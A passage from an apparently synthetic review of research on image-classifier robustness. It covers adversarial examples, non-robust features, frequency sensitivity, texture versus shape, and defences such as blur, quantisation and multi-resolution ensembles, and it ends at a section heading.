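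If the classes do not differ at a frequency, the best weight for that frequency is zero. Networks seem to approximate this. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that they have a strong built-in tendency to ignore features that do not help separate the classes.

Photographs also aren't Gaussian. Waves of many frequencies line up to form edges. The amount of detail also varies from picture to picture, so the same change is more unusual in a picture of clear sky than in one of gravel. A higher probability density doesn't necessarily mean a more typical image, since erasing all the fine detail from an image would raise its density.

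### Training on seemingly mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether real networks can classify photographs from weak cues alone. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker changes every image, within some limit, to minimise the product. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. The definition does not depend on frequency, so a non-robust feature may be a broad pattern.

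The researchers took each training image, chose a target class and changed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. For CIFAR-10, the change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. They then labelled the image as the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

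In one version, the target label was random. In another, it followed a fixed rule, so all dogs, for instance, got the same wrong label. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
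| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned only the visible content of the fixed-target images would have done even worse, because it would have labelled every dog as a cat. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed such cues from the training images. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for both, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. A network trained normally on the adjusted images had good accuracy on ordinary test images and considerable accuracy on adversarially perturbed ones. When they used a standard network to make the images, the robustness almost disappeared. Vulnerability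 thus depends on the cues in the training images as well as on the training method.

These results challenge the low-density argument because they trace some adversarial examples to patterns the network learned correctly from plenty of data.

### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features and trained on the random-target version of CIFAR-10 classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. This is a lower bound on the leakage, so the 63.3% accuracy overstates what non-robust features can do alone. On the fixed-target version, the same method gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% accuracy is more trustworthy.

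*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful cues. Nakkiran searched for image changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained from different starting parameters. Changing each colour value by at most 8/255, the attack fooled its target on 98.6% of images. A newly trained network gave these altered images the attack's intended label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

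Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Networks trained on standard adversarial examples classified 24% to 33% of ordinary test images correctly, depending on how the attack measured the size of a change. Networks trained on the new kind got under 3% right, because they had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran showed the same thing with an artificial task that has no weak cues. The network had to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But after the network had fitted nearly all of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for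 only one pass through the data was robust. This failure comes from overfitting and is close to what Paknezhad and colleagues describe in their data sparsity hypothesis.

In a response published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and co-authors said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some evidently do and some do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts this distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not use non-robust features.

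The weak cues are more useful in some kinds of training than in others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images. They therefore see these features as shortcuts specific to training with labels. However, networks that learned without labels from robust features were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack, so removing weak cues from the data may not be enough to make networks robust.

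Ordinary training may favour weak cues partly because there are so many of them. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study artificial data in which robust features are strong but sparse, while non-robust features are fragile but dense. They prove that models mainly learn the dense features under ordinary training, and that adversarial training makes them learn the robust ones more strongly.

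### Networks trained on filtered images

Jo and Bengio changed the fine detail of images while keeping the objects recognisable. They removed either all waves above a certain frequency or a random tenth of all waves from CIFAR-10 images. They trained a 200-layer network on each kind of image and tested it on every kind. The table gives error rates.

| Trained on | Normal images | High frequencies removed | Random tenth removed |
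|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| High frequencies removed | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random tenth removed | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three kinds | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

Removing fine detail (high frequencies) from images more than quadrupled the errors of the network trained on normal images. A second network, trained without this detail, made only about one more error per 100 normal images than the first, so the first did not need the detail to do well and had come to depend on it only because it was in the training images.

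A lack of similar training images explains these errors better than low density does. In the Gaussian picture, removing high frequencies moves an image to a region of higher density, yet the network did much worse on the filtered images. Adding filtered images to the training set reduced the largest difference between test sets to about 2 percentage points. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network what the objects are, and compare it with adversarial training, which also protects mainly against the kinds of changes included in training. Extra depth did not help, since a 92-layer network gave similar results.

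Some predictions depend on detail that people can hardly see. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which looks nearly blank. They show eight images for which a network labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. They selected these eight, so the examples show that this happens but not how often.

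The same researchers trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of images, then tested them on normal images. Training on low frequencies gave 62% to 77% accuracy, depending on where they divided low from high, and training on high frequencies gave 9% to 20%. Low frequencies are evidently much more useful for classifying normal images. But the high-frequency networks were also at a disadvantage in this test, because they had never seen an image with its broad areas of colour intact.

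Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this mismatch by filtering both the training and the test images. On ImageNet, networks reached more than 50% accuracy with only high frequencies that people can barely see, and more than 30% with only low frequencies, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a lot of information about the class.

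### The trade-off between noise and fog

Yin and colleagues found that making networks less sensitive to fine detail improves their performance on some corruptions and worsens it on others. This suggests that networks don't fail only on fine detail.

Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs contain little power at high frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail first. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies. The researchers compared four CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations. They averaged the corruption results over five levels of severity.

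| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Grain from low light | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Adversarial training and training with noise both made networks depend more on low frequencies. This made them more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog. This trade-off may explain why adversarially trained networks did so badly on severe fog in the RobustBench example.

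Frequency is only part of the explanation, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise that matched fog's strength at every frequency but lacked the structure of real fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

Adversarial attacks aren't confined to fine detail. When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, the changes to the images were spread evenly over all frequencies, which is a high-frequency pattern only in comparison with photographs. On an adversarially trained network, the changes were mostly at low frequencies. When the researchers instead added waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to images, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

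There is probably no single band of frequencies where all networks are weak. Modas cites work in which classifiers were more sensitive to small changes at low frequencies than at high ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that each model is consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

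### Frequencies that people use

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which spatial frequencies 14 people and 76 networks rely on to classify images. Each person and network sorted low-contrast greyscale photographs from ImageNet into 16 categories. The researchers added noise in one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band was enough, the person or network relied on that band.

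People relied on a band of frequencies one octave wide (the highest is twice the lowest), typically around 28 to 56 cycles per image. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cycle spans only 4 to 8 pixels, so people rely on fairly fine structure and not on the overall layout. They use a band of the same width to recognise letters.

The networks' bands were two to four times as wide as the human band and extended to both higher and lower frequencies, so noise outside the human band can make a network fail while people hardly notice it. Adversarial training made networks more robust but widened their bands even further, so a narrow band cannot be the only route to robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether narrowing a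 network's band would make it more robust.

### Texture or local shape?

In 2019, Geirhos and co-authors tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, and had people and networks classify the images. People chose the shape in about 99% of cases, while standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to choose the texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture.

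In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question this conclusion. The borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that gave the "texture" answer may have used those instead. The textures also covered the background, which gave them more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Finally, a forced choice measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict, not how much it depends on each cue in a normal photograph.

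Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of cue at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to break up the shapes of parts as well. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

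| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 relied on local shape far more than on texture. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shape was missing, and CLIP came close to people on every measure. These networks therefore need not rely heavily on one kind of local cue.

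In tests with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place, so the table may understate how much networks rely on texture. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could cause errors unrelated to shape. The researchers also chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Still, the difference between 27.6% and 79.5% is large, and the older experiment did not separate texture from local shape.

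The revision matters for the argument about fine detail because local shape falls between coarse layout and the finest texture in scale. Each piece in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A network that depends on shapes of about that size could lose accuracy if a developer shrinks or blurs the image too much.

### Learning background that does not help

A common explanation of failures under shift is that networks learn misleading correlations, such as the one between cows and grass in photos. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks can also learn background features that are unrelated to the label.

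In their mathematical model, each image is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the class, and background features, whose strength is random and independent of the class. The core features alone are enough to classify every image. The background strengths lie between 0 and 1 during training and between −1 and 0 in the shifted test. The researchers prove that a two-layer network trained in the usual way classifies new images from the training distribution correctly but fails after the shift.

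The cause is how units switch on and off. A unit that has started to respond to one class is active mostly on images of that class, so each training step adds those images, including their backgrounds, to its weights. Images of the other class rarely activate the unit, so they do not cancel the background. After the shift, the background lowers the unit's input and can switch it off, which also removes the core signal. Units in a linear network never switch off, so the contributions of the two classes cancel and the problem does not arise.

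This seems to conflict with Modas's finding that networks ignore features that don't separate the classes. The discrepancy may arise because the background in this model always has a positive average during training, so it acts like a constant that units can absorb. The grey borders that Haldar and colleagues added to digits had a similar effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to produce robustness directly by training new networks to reproduce the internal features of "teacher" models, such as CLIP, that handle shifts well. The new networks were about as accurate as their teachers on familiar images. But on shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard networks and the teachers, and they did worse still on wildlife-camera photographs. The researchers attribute this shortfall to feature contamination. A simpler explanation is that the new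 networks were not trained on the teachers' features for unfamiliar kinds of picture. CLIP itself does poorly on drawings when trained only on natural photographs, which supports this explanation.

### Coarse and fine changes to the same pictures

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, compared coarse and fine changes in one experiment. They altered BigGAN's internal values while it generated a picture. Altering its early layers changes large features, such as the shape of a building, and altering its late layers changes small ones, such as the texture of a brick. They searched for the smallest alteration that made a classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label, and asked five people whether the picture still showed the original class.

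The table gives the average size of the alteration, so higher numbers mean greater robustness. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | Early layers (coarse) | Middle layers | Late layers (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| EfficientNet-B4, a more accurate network | 97 | 22 | 24 |

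Adversarial training made ResNet-50 about 19 times as robust to fine changes but less than half as robust to coarse ones. A second adversarially trained network showed the same pattern. Dunn and colleagues suggest that such networks have to depend more on coarse features, which agrees with the results for fog. EfficientNet-B4 was more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 at every level of detail, so a network can be more robust to fine changes without being less robust to coarse ones.

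### When fine cues are the right evidence

Discarding texture helps when texture correlates with where the photographs were taken and not with the object. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to make predictions that do not depend on texture. They used pictures of office objects from a webcam, a better camera and Amazon's website. The webcam and camera pictures have similar backgrounds, which differ from those in the Amazon pictures.

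| Trained on | Tested on | With texture | Without texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam and camera | Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Amazon and webcam | Camera | 40.5% | 34.3% |
| Amazon and camera | Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% |

Ignoring texture helped only when the test backgrounds were new. When the test pictures shared backgrounds with some training pictures, the background was a useful clue, and ignoring it lowered accuracy. The accuracies are low because the classifiers used simple precomputed features, but one would expect this pattern if texture mainly identified the surroundings.

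In other tasks, texture identifies what the image shows. Burgert and colleagues found that weakening texture harmed the performance of networks for aerial and satellite images much more than that of networks for ordinary photographs. Fields and residential areas have no typical outline, so their repeating patterns are the natural way to recognise them. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, which doctors also use to examine skin or stained tissue. A network that ignored these cues might withstand more kinds of corruption, but it would lose information it needs for the task.

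Even a relevant cue can be unreliable if it is small or faint, because compression, a cheaper camera or grain from low light can hide it even when no one is attacking the model. For example, a small tumour on a scan is the right evidence for a diagnosis, but a network can use it reliably only if the scanner and the image file preserve details that small.

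## Does blurring, shrinking or coarsely rounding the image help?

Coarsening images makes classifiers more reliable under blur and random noise, but protects them only weakly against changes chosen to fool them. Coarsening also usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because the discarded detail was often useful. Much of this pattern can be understood by considering a single block of pixels.

### Averaging a block of four pixels

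Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of four neighbouring greyscale pixels, with weights of either (1, 1, 1, 1) or (3, −1, 3, −1). Both sets sum to 4, so they give the same score to any block of uniform brightness. If an attacker can change each pixel by one unit, the largest shift in the score is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, which is 4 for the first set and 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 for the second.

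Replacing every pixel with the block's average turns the second classifier into the first. Each original pixel then has the same effective weight of 1, so the worst-case shift falls from 8 to 4.

Averaging the four pixels only removes the classifier's reliance on differences between them. An attacker who raises all four by one unit also raises their average by one unit, and so can still shift the score by 4. Averaging doesn't help a classifier that already used even weights. The same is true for random noise. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard deviation is 2 with even weights and about 4.5 with uneven ones, which averaging reduces to 2.

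Averaging can also remove useful information. If one class's images have slightly brighter first and third pixels and equally darker second and fourth pixels, the averages are the same as in a plain block, and the cue is lost. If all four pixels are brighter by the same amount, the cue survives averaging, but an attacker can still erase it by darkening every pixel by that amount.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, analyse a classifier that takes averaging to its limit by adding up every colour value in the image and checking whether the total is above half the maximum. They prove that for large images with a fixed number of brightness levels, no classifier can beat this one's robustness by more than a constant factor. The result is about the set of all possible images, nearly all of which look like static, so it sets no limit for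 photographs. The classifier is still a clear example of gaining robustness by discarding information, since it can only tell bright images from dark ones.

### Training on blurred images

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The blur's standard deviation, σ, measured in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. Researchers often blur only the training images, which changes what the network learns but removes no detail from the images it later classifies.

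Much of this research comes from vision science, because infants' vision is blurred at first. According to Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Vogelsang and co-authors trained a network to recognise faces in pictures that started out blurred and gradually became sharp. It learned to recognise faces across a wide range of blur, whereas a network trained only on sharp faces recognised only sharp ones.

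Training on blurred images before sharp ones worked much less well for objects. Yoshihara and colleagues trained AlexNet on 40,517 photographs in 16 classes, using only sharp images, only blurred images, a gradual change from blurred to sharp, or an equal mix of both throughout. Only the mix produced good recognition across a wide range of blur, similar to that of people who did the same task. The network trained from blurred to sharp was barely better at recognising blurred images than the one trained only on sharp images. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit likewise lasted only as long as blurred images stayed in the training set.

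Even with the mixture, the network did not learn a general rule about blur. Yoshihara and colleagues left the blurred images of 8 of the 16 classes out of training. The network then correctly classified 87% of blurred images from the other classes, but only 5% of those from the 8 classes it had seen only in sharp images, compared with 6% for random guessing. It had probably learned that blurred images never belong to those classes. When they left out blurred images for just one class, accuracy on its blurred images was 19%.

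Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, tested networks on a wider range of shifts, covering 19 kinds of image corruption. They trained eight convolutional networks on greyscale ImageNet photographs in three ways: with sharp images only, with weak blur (69% of images stayed sharp) and with strong blur (equal shares of σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels).

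Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of them. Strong blur training helped greatly with other kinds of blur and with pixel noise, and also helped with JPEG compression and pixelation. It did not help with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast, which fits the trade-off between noise and fog that Yin and colleagues found.

The gains against chosen changes were small. The table gives accuracy under attack.

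| Limit on the change | Sharp images only | Weak blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 per colour value | 13.61% | – | 19.63% |
| Euclidean length of 1 | 4.47% | 7.14% | 12.04% |

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so even the networks trained with strong blur remained very fragile.

The two studies differ on how much training with blur makes networks favour outlines over textures. On pictures that combine one object's outline with another's texture, Jang and Tong's networks trained with strong blur chose the outline more than 60% of the time, far more often than standard networks. Yoshihara and colleagues found only a slight shift towards outlines, perhaps because their blur never exceeded σ = 4. Jang and Tong describe the loss in ordinary performance as minimal and recommend blur as a standard addition to training. This seems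 reasonable for systems that will receive blurred or noisy photographs.

### Simulated peripheral vision

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, blurred images in training and in use. Their method, R-Blur, imitates the human eye, which sees sharply and in full colour only near the point where it is looking. R-Blur adds random noise to an image, keeps the area around a chosen point fairly sharp, and makes the rest greyer and more blurred the further it is from that point. In testing, the network processes each image five times, with a different point in focus each time.

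The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The corruptions exclude Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, which R-Blur itself applies. The attacks either changed each colour value by at most 0.008 (about two steps on the 0-to-255 scale) or changed the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2.

| Network | Unaltered images | 17 kinds of corruption | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
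| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur and adversarial training each lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 9 to 10 percentage points. R-Blur gave less than half as much protection against attacks as adversarial training, but handled corruptions better. Shah and Raj estimate that choosing perfectly where to focus would bring R-Blur's accuracy on unaltered images to within 2% of the ordinary network's.

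When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time on a ten-class dataset, the noise added during training contributed most to the improvement, followed by the blur that increases with distance. Blurring the whole image evenly with σ = 10.5 pixels improved robustness very slightly and reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

That last result is evidence that fine detail is not solely to blame. A blur of this strength reduces a wave with 12 cycles across a 224-pixel image to 0.2% of its original amplitude, so almost no fine detail can have reached the network. The attacks probably worked by slightly brightening and darkening broad areas, much as an attacker can still shift the average of a block.

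### Fewer brightness levels

Rounding each colour value to one of a few levels also discards small differences. This helped with handwritten digits in the thresholding test by Schmidt and colleagues, probably because few pixels in a digit are close enough to the threshold for a small change to move them across it.

In photographs, many pixel values lie between the extremes. Suppose they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a classifier rounds each one to 0 or 1, and an attacker can raise each one by 8/255, or about 0.03. About 3% of the values cross the threshold, and each of those changes by 1, so the average shift is about 0.03, the same as without rounding. With more levels, more values cross a threshold but each moves less, and the average stays the same. Rounding therefore gives a linear classifier no protection on such images. This may be why thresholding did not help with CIFAR-10.

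In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found that robustness depends heavily on how pixel values are distributed. They increased the contrast of CIFAR-10 images by pushing every value towards 0 or 1. At their level 16 setting, a value of 0.55 becomes about 0.87. They then adversarially trained networks on the altered images and attacked the networks with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

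| CIFAR-10 version | Accuracy on unattacked images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| Level 16 | 80.0% | 79.7% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on unattacked images hardly changed up to this level, so the objects evidently remained recognisable.

This doesn't make higher contrast a defence, because the attacks changed the high-contrast images, not the original photographs. If a classifier raised the contrast of its input in this way, an attacker could change an original value from 0.49 to 0.51 and the classifier would receive a jump from 0.19 to 0.81. Ding and colleagues therefore treat each version as a new dataset. Their results suggest that networks trained on two equally recognisable sets of photographs can differ greatly in robustness.

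They also softened the edges of handwritten digits. This removed fine detail but made adversarially trained networks less robust, because it introduced more grey values. With the strongest softening, 89.6% of predictions withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The researchers then reduced the contrast of a purely black-and-white version until its classes were as close together as those of the softened digits. On that version, 98.5% of predictions withstood changes of that size, so the distance between classes doesn't explain the difference in robustness.

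Reducing pictures of clothing to black-and-white edges lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 92.7% to 88.3% with ordinary training, but raised accuracy on attacked images from 65.3% to 86.6% with adversarial training. Again, the attacker could change only the edge pictures, not the photographs they came from.

Dai and Gifford prove a related limit for the set of all possible images. Their formula applies to any class that contains at most half of all 32 by 32 colour images. With 256 brightness levels per colour, it implies that fewer than 1% of the images in the class can stay in it under every change with a Euclidean length of 3.7. With 16 levels, that length is 9.6. So coarser levels could allow more robust classifiers, but partly because the calculation restricts the attacker to the same 16 levels.

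JPEG compression both rounds an image and removes fine detail. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their amplitudes, usually more coarsely for finer patterns. The rounding removes many small changes, but it enlarges a change that pushes an amplitude to the next rounding step. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, JPEG compression was nearly always a weaker defence than the best adversarial training.

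### Several resolutions at once

A classifier can also receive coarse copies of an image alongside the original, so that no detail is lost. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave networks each CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, with the smaller copies enlarged back to full size. They also added noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. Using four copies quadruples the number of input values, from 3,072 to 12,288, although all of them come from the same image. The idea is that an attack must then work at several scales at once.

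They also trained a separate classifier on the output of each of the network's layers, because they had noticed that an attack on the final answer often leaves earlier layers largely unaffected. They combined the classifiers' answers with a rule that limits the influence of any overconfident classifier.

The first results used no adversarial training. The multi-resolution input alone gave a robust accuracy of about 41% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. Combining layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such models raised it to 72%, close to the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Accuracy on unaltered images was between 87% and 90%.

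Most of this robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the published version, which combines layers within a single model, and tested it on 100 images from each dataset.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
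| Strongest attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The model's randomness and its rule for combining answers had made its weaknesses hard for the standard attacks to find. The earlier 41% figure for multi-resolution input alone may be similarly unreliable, because it comes from standard attacks on a randomised model. The defended model was also about 6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined, though the two networks have different designs.

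The first version of the re-evaluation reported almost no robustness, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that a programming error had allowed changes of up to 160/255, 20 times the stated limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers.

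Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. When shown altered pictures of a house and the sea, a lecture audience mostly chose "road" and "mountain", as the model did. This evidence is thin because there were only two small pictures and the audience had to choose from a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the changes looked meaningful, but say others did not. They warn that attacks people can interpret are not a reliable sign of a robust model.

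### Accuracy lost at low resolution

In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 large pretrained models, versions of CLIP and similar models, on low-resolution images from 15 datasets. These models choose the class name that best matches an image, without training on that dataset. The researchers shrank each image, then enlarged it to the size the model expects, which removed detail without changing the number of input values.

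The table gives average accuracy for three models of similar size.

| Model | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1% | 53.5% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| MetaCLIP | 23.4% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 24.8% | 49.8% | 63.6% | 68.3% | 70.4% |

Shrinking images to 128 pixels a side lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, but shrinking them to 32 lowered it by 16 to 22. Many of the errors were reasonable, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle. Larger models were generally more robust, and the quality of the pretraining data mattered more than the quantity. Software designed to restore missing detail lowered accuracy further at 16 by 16 pixels. For EVA-CLIP, the best of five such programs reduced average accuracy from 25.0% to 20.9% in a test with slightly different image preparation.

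Some of the loss comes from a mismatch between training and test images rather than missing information. Models designed for 336 by 336 pixels generally lost more accuracy than their 224-pixel counterparts, probably because the tiny pictures had to be enlarged more. Pathak and colleagues added a small set of adjustable values to each model and trained only these, using synthetic pictures at several resolutions. MetaCLIP's accuracy at 16 by 16 pixels rose from 23.4% to 30.2%, while its accuracy at full resolution fell from 69.4% to 67.9%. The improved model still got most of the tiny pictures wrong, so missing detail probably causes much of the loss.

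Conversely, a network that Yoshihara and colleagues trained on 1,000 classes using only blurred images could barely recognise sharp ones. Developers who choose coarse inputs therefore need to coarsen images in the same way in training and in use, or train on a mixture of coarse and sharp images.

The loss is most serious when the evidence is small, as it can be in medical images. Suppose a scan 2,240 pixels wide contains a diagnostic spot of 3 by 3 pixels that is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. Shrinking the scan to 224 pixels wide replaces each block of 10 by 10 pixels with its average. If the spot lies inside one block, it raises that average by only 9 × 0.3/100 = 0.027, which noise or compression can easily hide.

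Shrinking also makes this spot easier to attack. On the full-size scan, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can reduce the spot's contrast from 0.30 to about 0.24 by darkening the spot and brightening its surroundings. On the shrunken scan, the same attacker can erase the spot completely. A coarser input can therefore make a classifier less robust as well as less accurate.

### Small training sets

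If coarsening helps by making the input space easier to cover, it should help most when training images are scarce. The results of Schmidt and colleagues fit this prediction, since training on thresholded digits took far fewer images. Ding and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 images and the full training set. On most versions of the digits, though not the black-and-white one, robust accuracy rose with more data up to about 27,000 images. CIFAR-10 did not show the same benefit. Its robust accuracy kept rising up to the full training set, and even with only two levels per colour, the effect of more data differed from that on the black-and-white digits.

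Blur also appeared to help more on smaller datasets. R-Blur lost relatively little accuracy under small and moderate attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class set of 48,000 images. On two datasets of more than a million images, even the weakest attacks reduced its accuracy to between 35% and 44%. Yoshihara and colleagues found that blur training helped across a wider range of blur with their 40,517 images than with the full ImageNet training set.

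In both comparisons, however, the smaller datasets also had far fewer classes (10 instead of 565 or 1,000 for R-Blur, and 16 instead of 1,000 for blur training). Telling a few broad classes apart requires less detail, so the number of classes could explain the difference even if training-set size had no effect. Yoshihara and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. The first layer of their 1,000-class network responded to finer patterns, probably because the network had to separate more similar objects.

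## Do shapes, concepts and object maps hold up better than pixels?

Blurring and shrinking treat every image alike. A network can instead learn to turn an image into a coarse description, such as a list of a bird's features or a map of the road, and a second network can answer from that description. Such systems often handle new backgrounds, colours and drawing styles better than pixel-based ones. They are not safer in general, because the first network, the encoder, still takes every pixel as input and can produce a wrong description.

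### When a coarse description helps

Suppose an encoder g turns an image x into a description, and a network f answers from that description, so the answer is f(g(x)). After a shift, the answer stays right if g still describes the image correctly and a correct description still determines the answer in the way f learned.

Suppose an encoder turns each image into a map that marks every pixel as road or not road, and f learned to steer a car from these maps in sunshine. The car can also drive in rain if the encoder still marks the road correctly. It will not stop at red lights, because the map does not show traffic lights.

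*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists three ways such a system can fail. The encoder may misread the image when its low-level appearance changes. The described features may occur in new proportions, so f no longer fits them. Or the description may leave out something essential, and then no choice of f would work.

Neither condition includes the number of pixels. The system f(g(x)) still depends on every colour value, so many tiny aligned changes can mislead the encoder, just as they can mislead a linear classifier.

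### Better models are usually better everywhere

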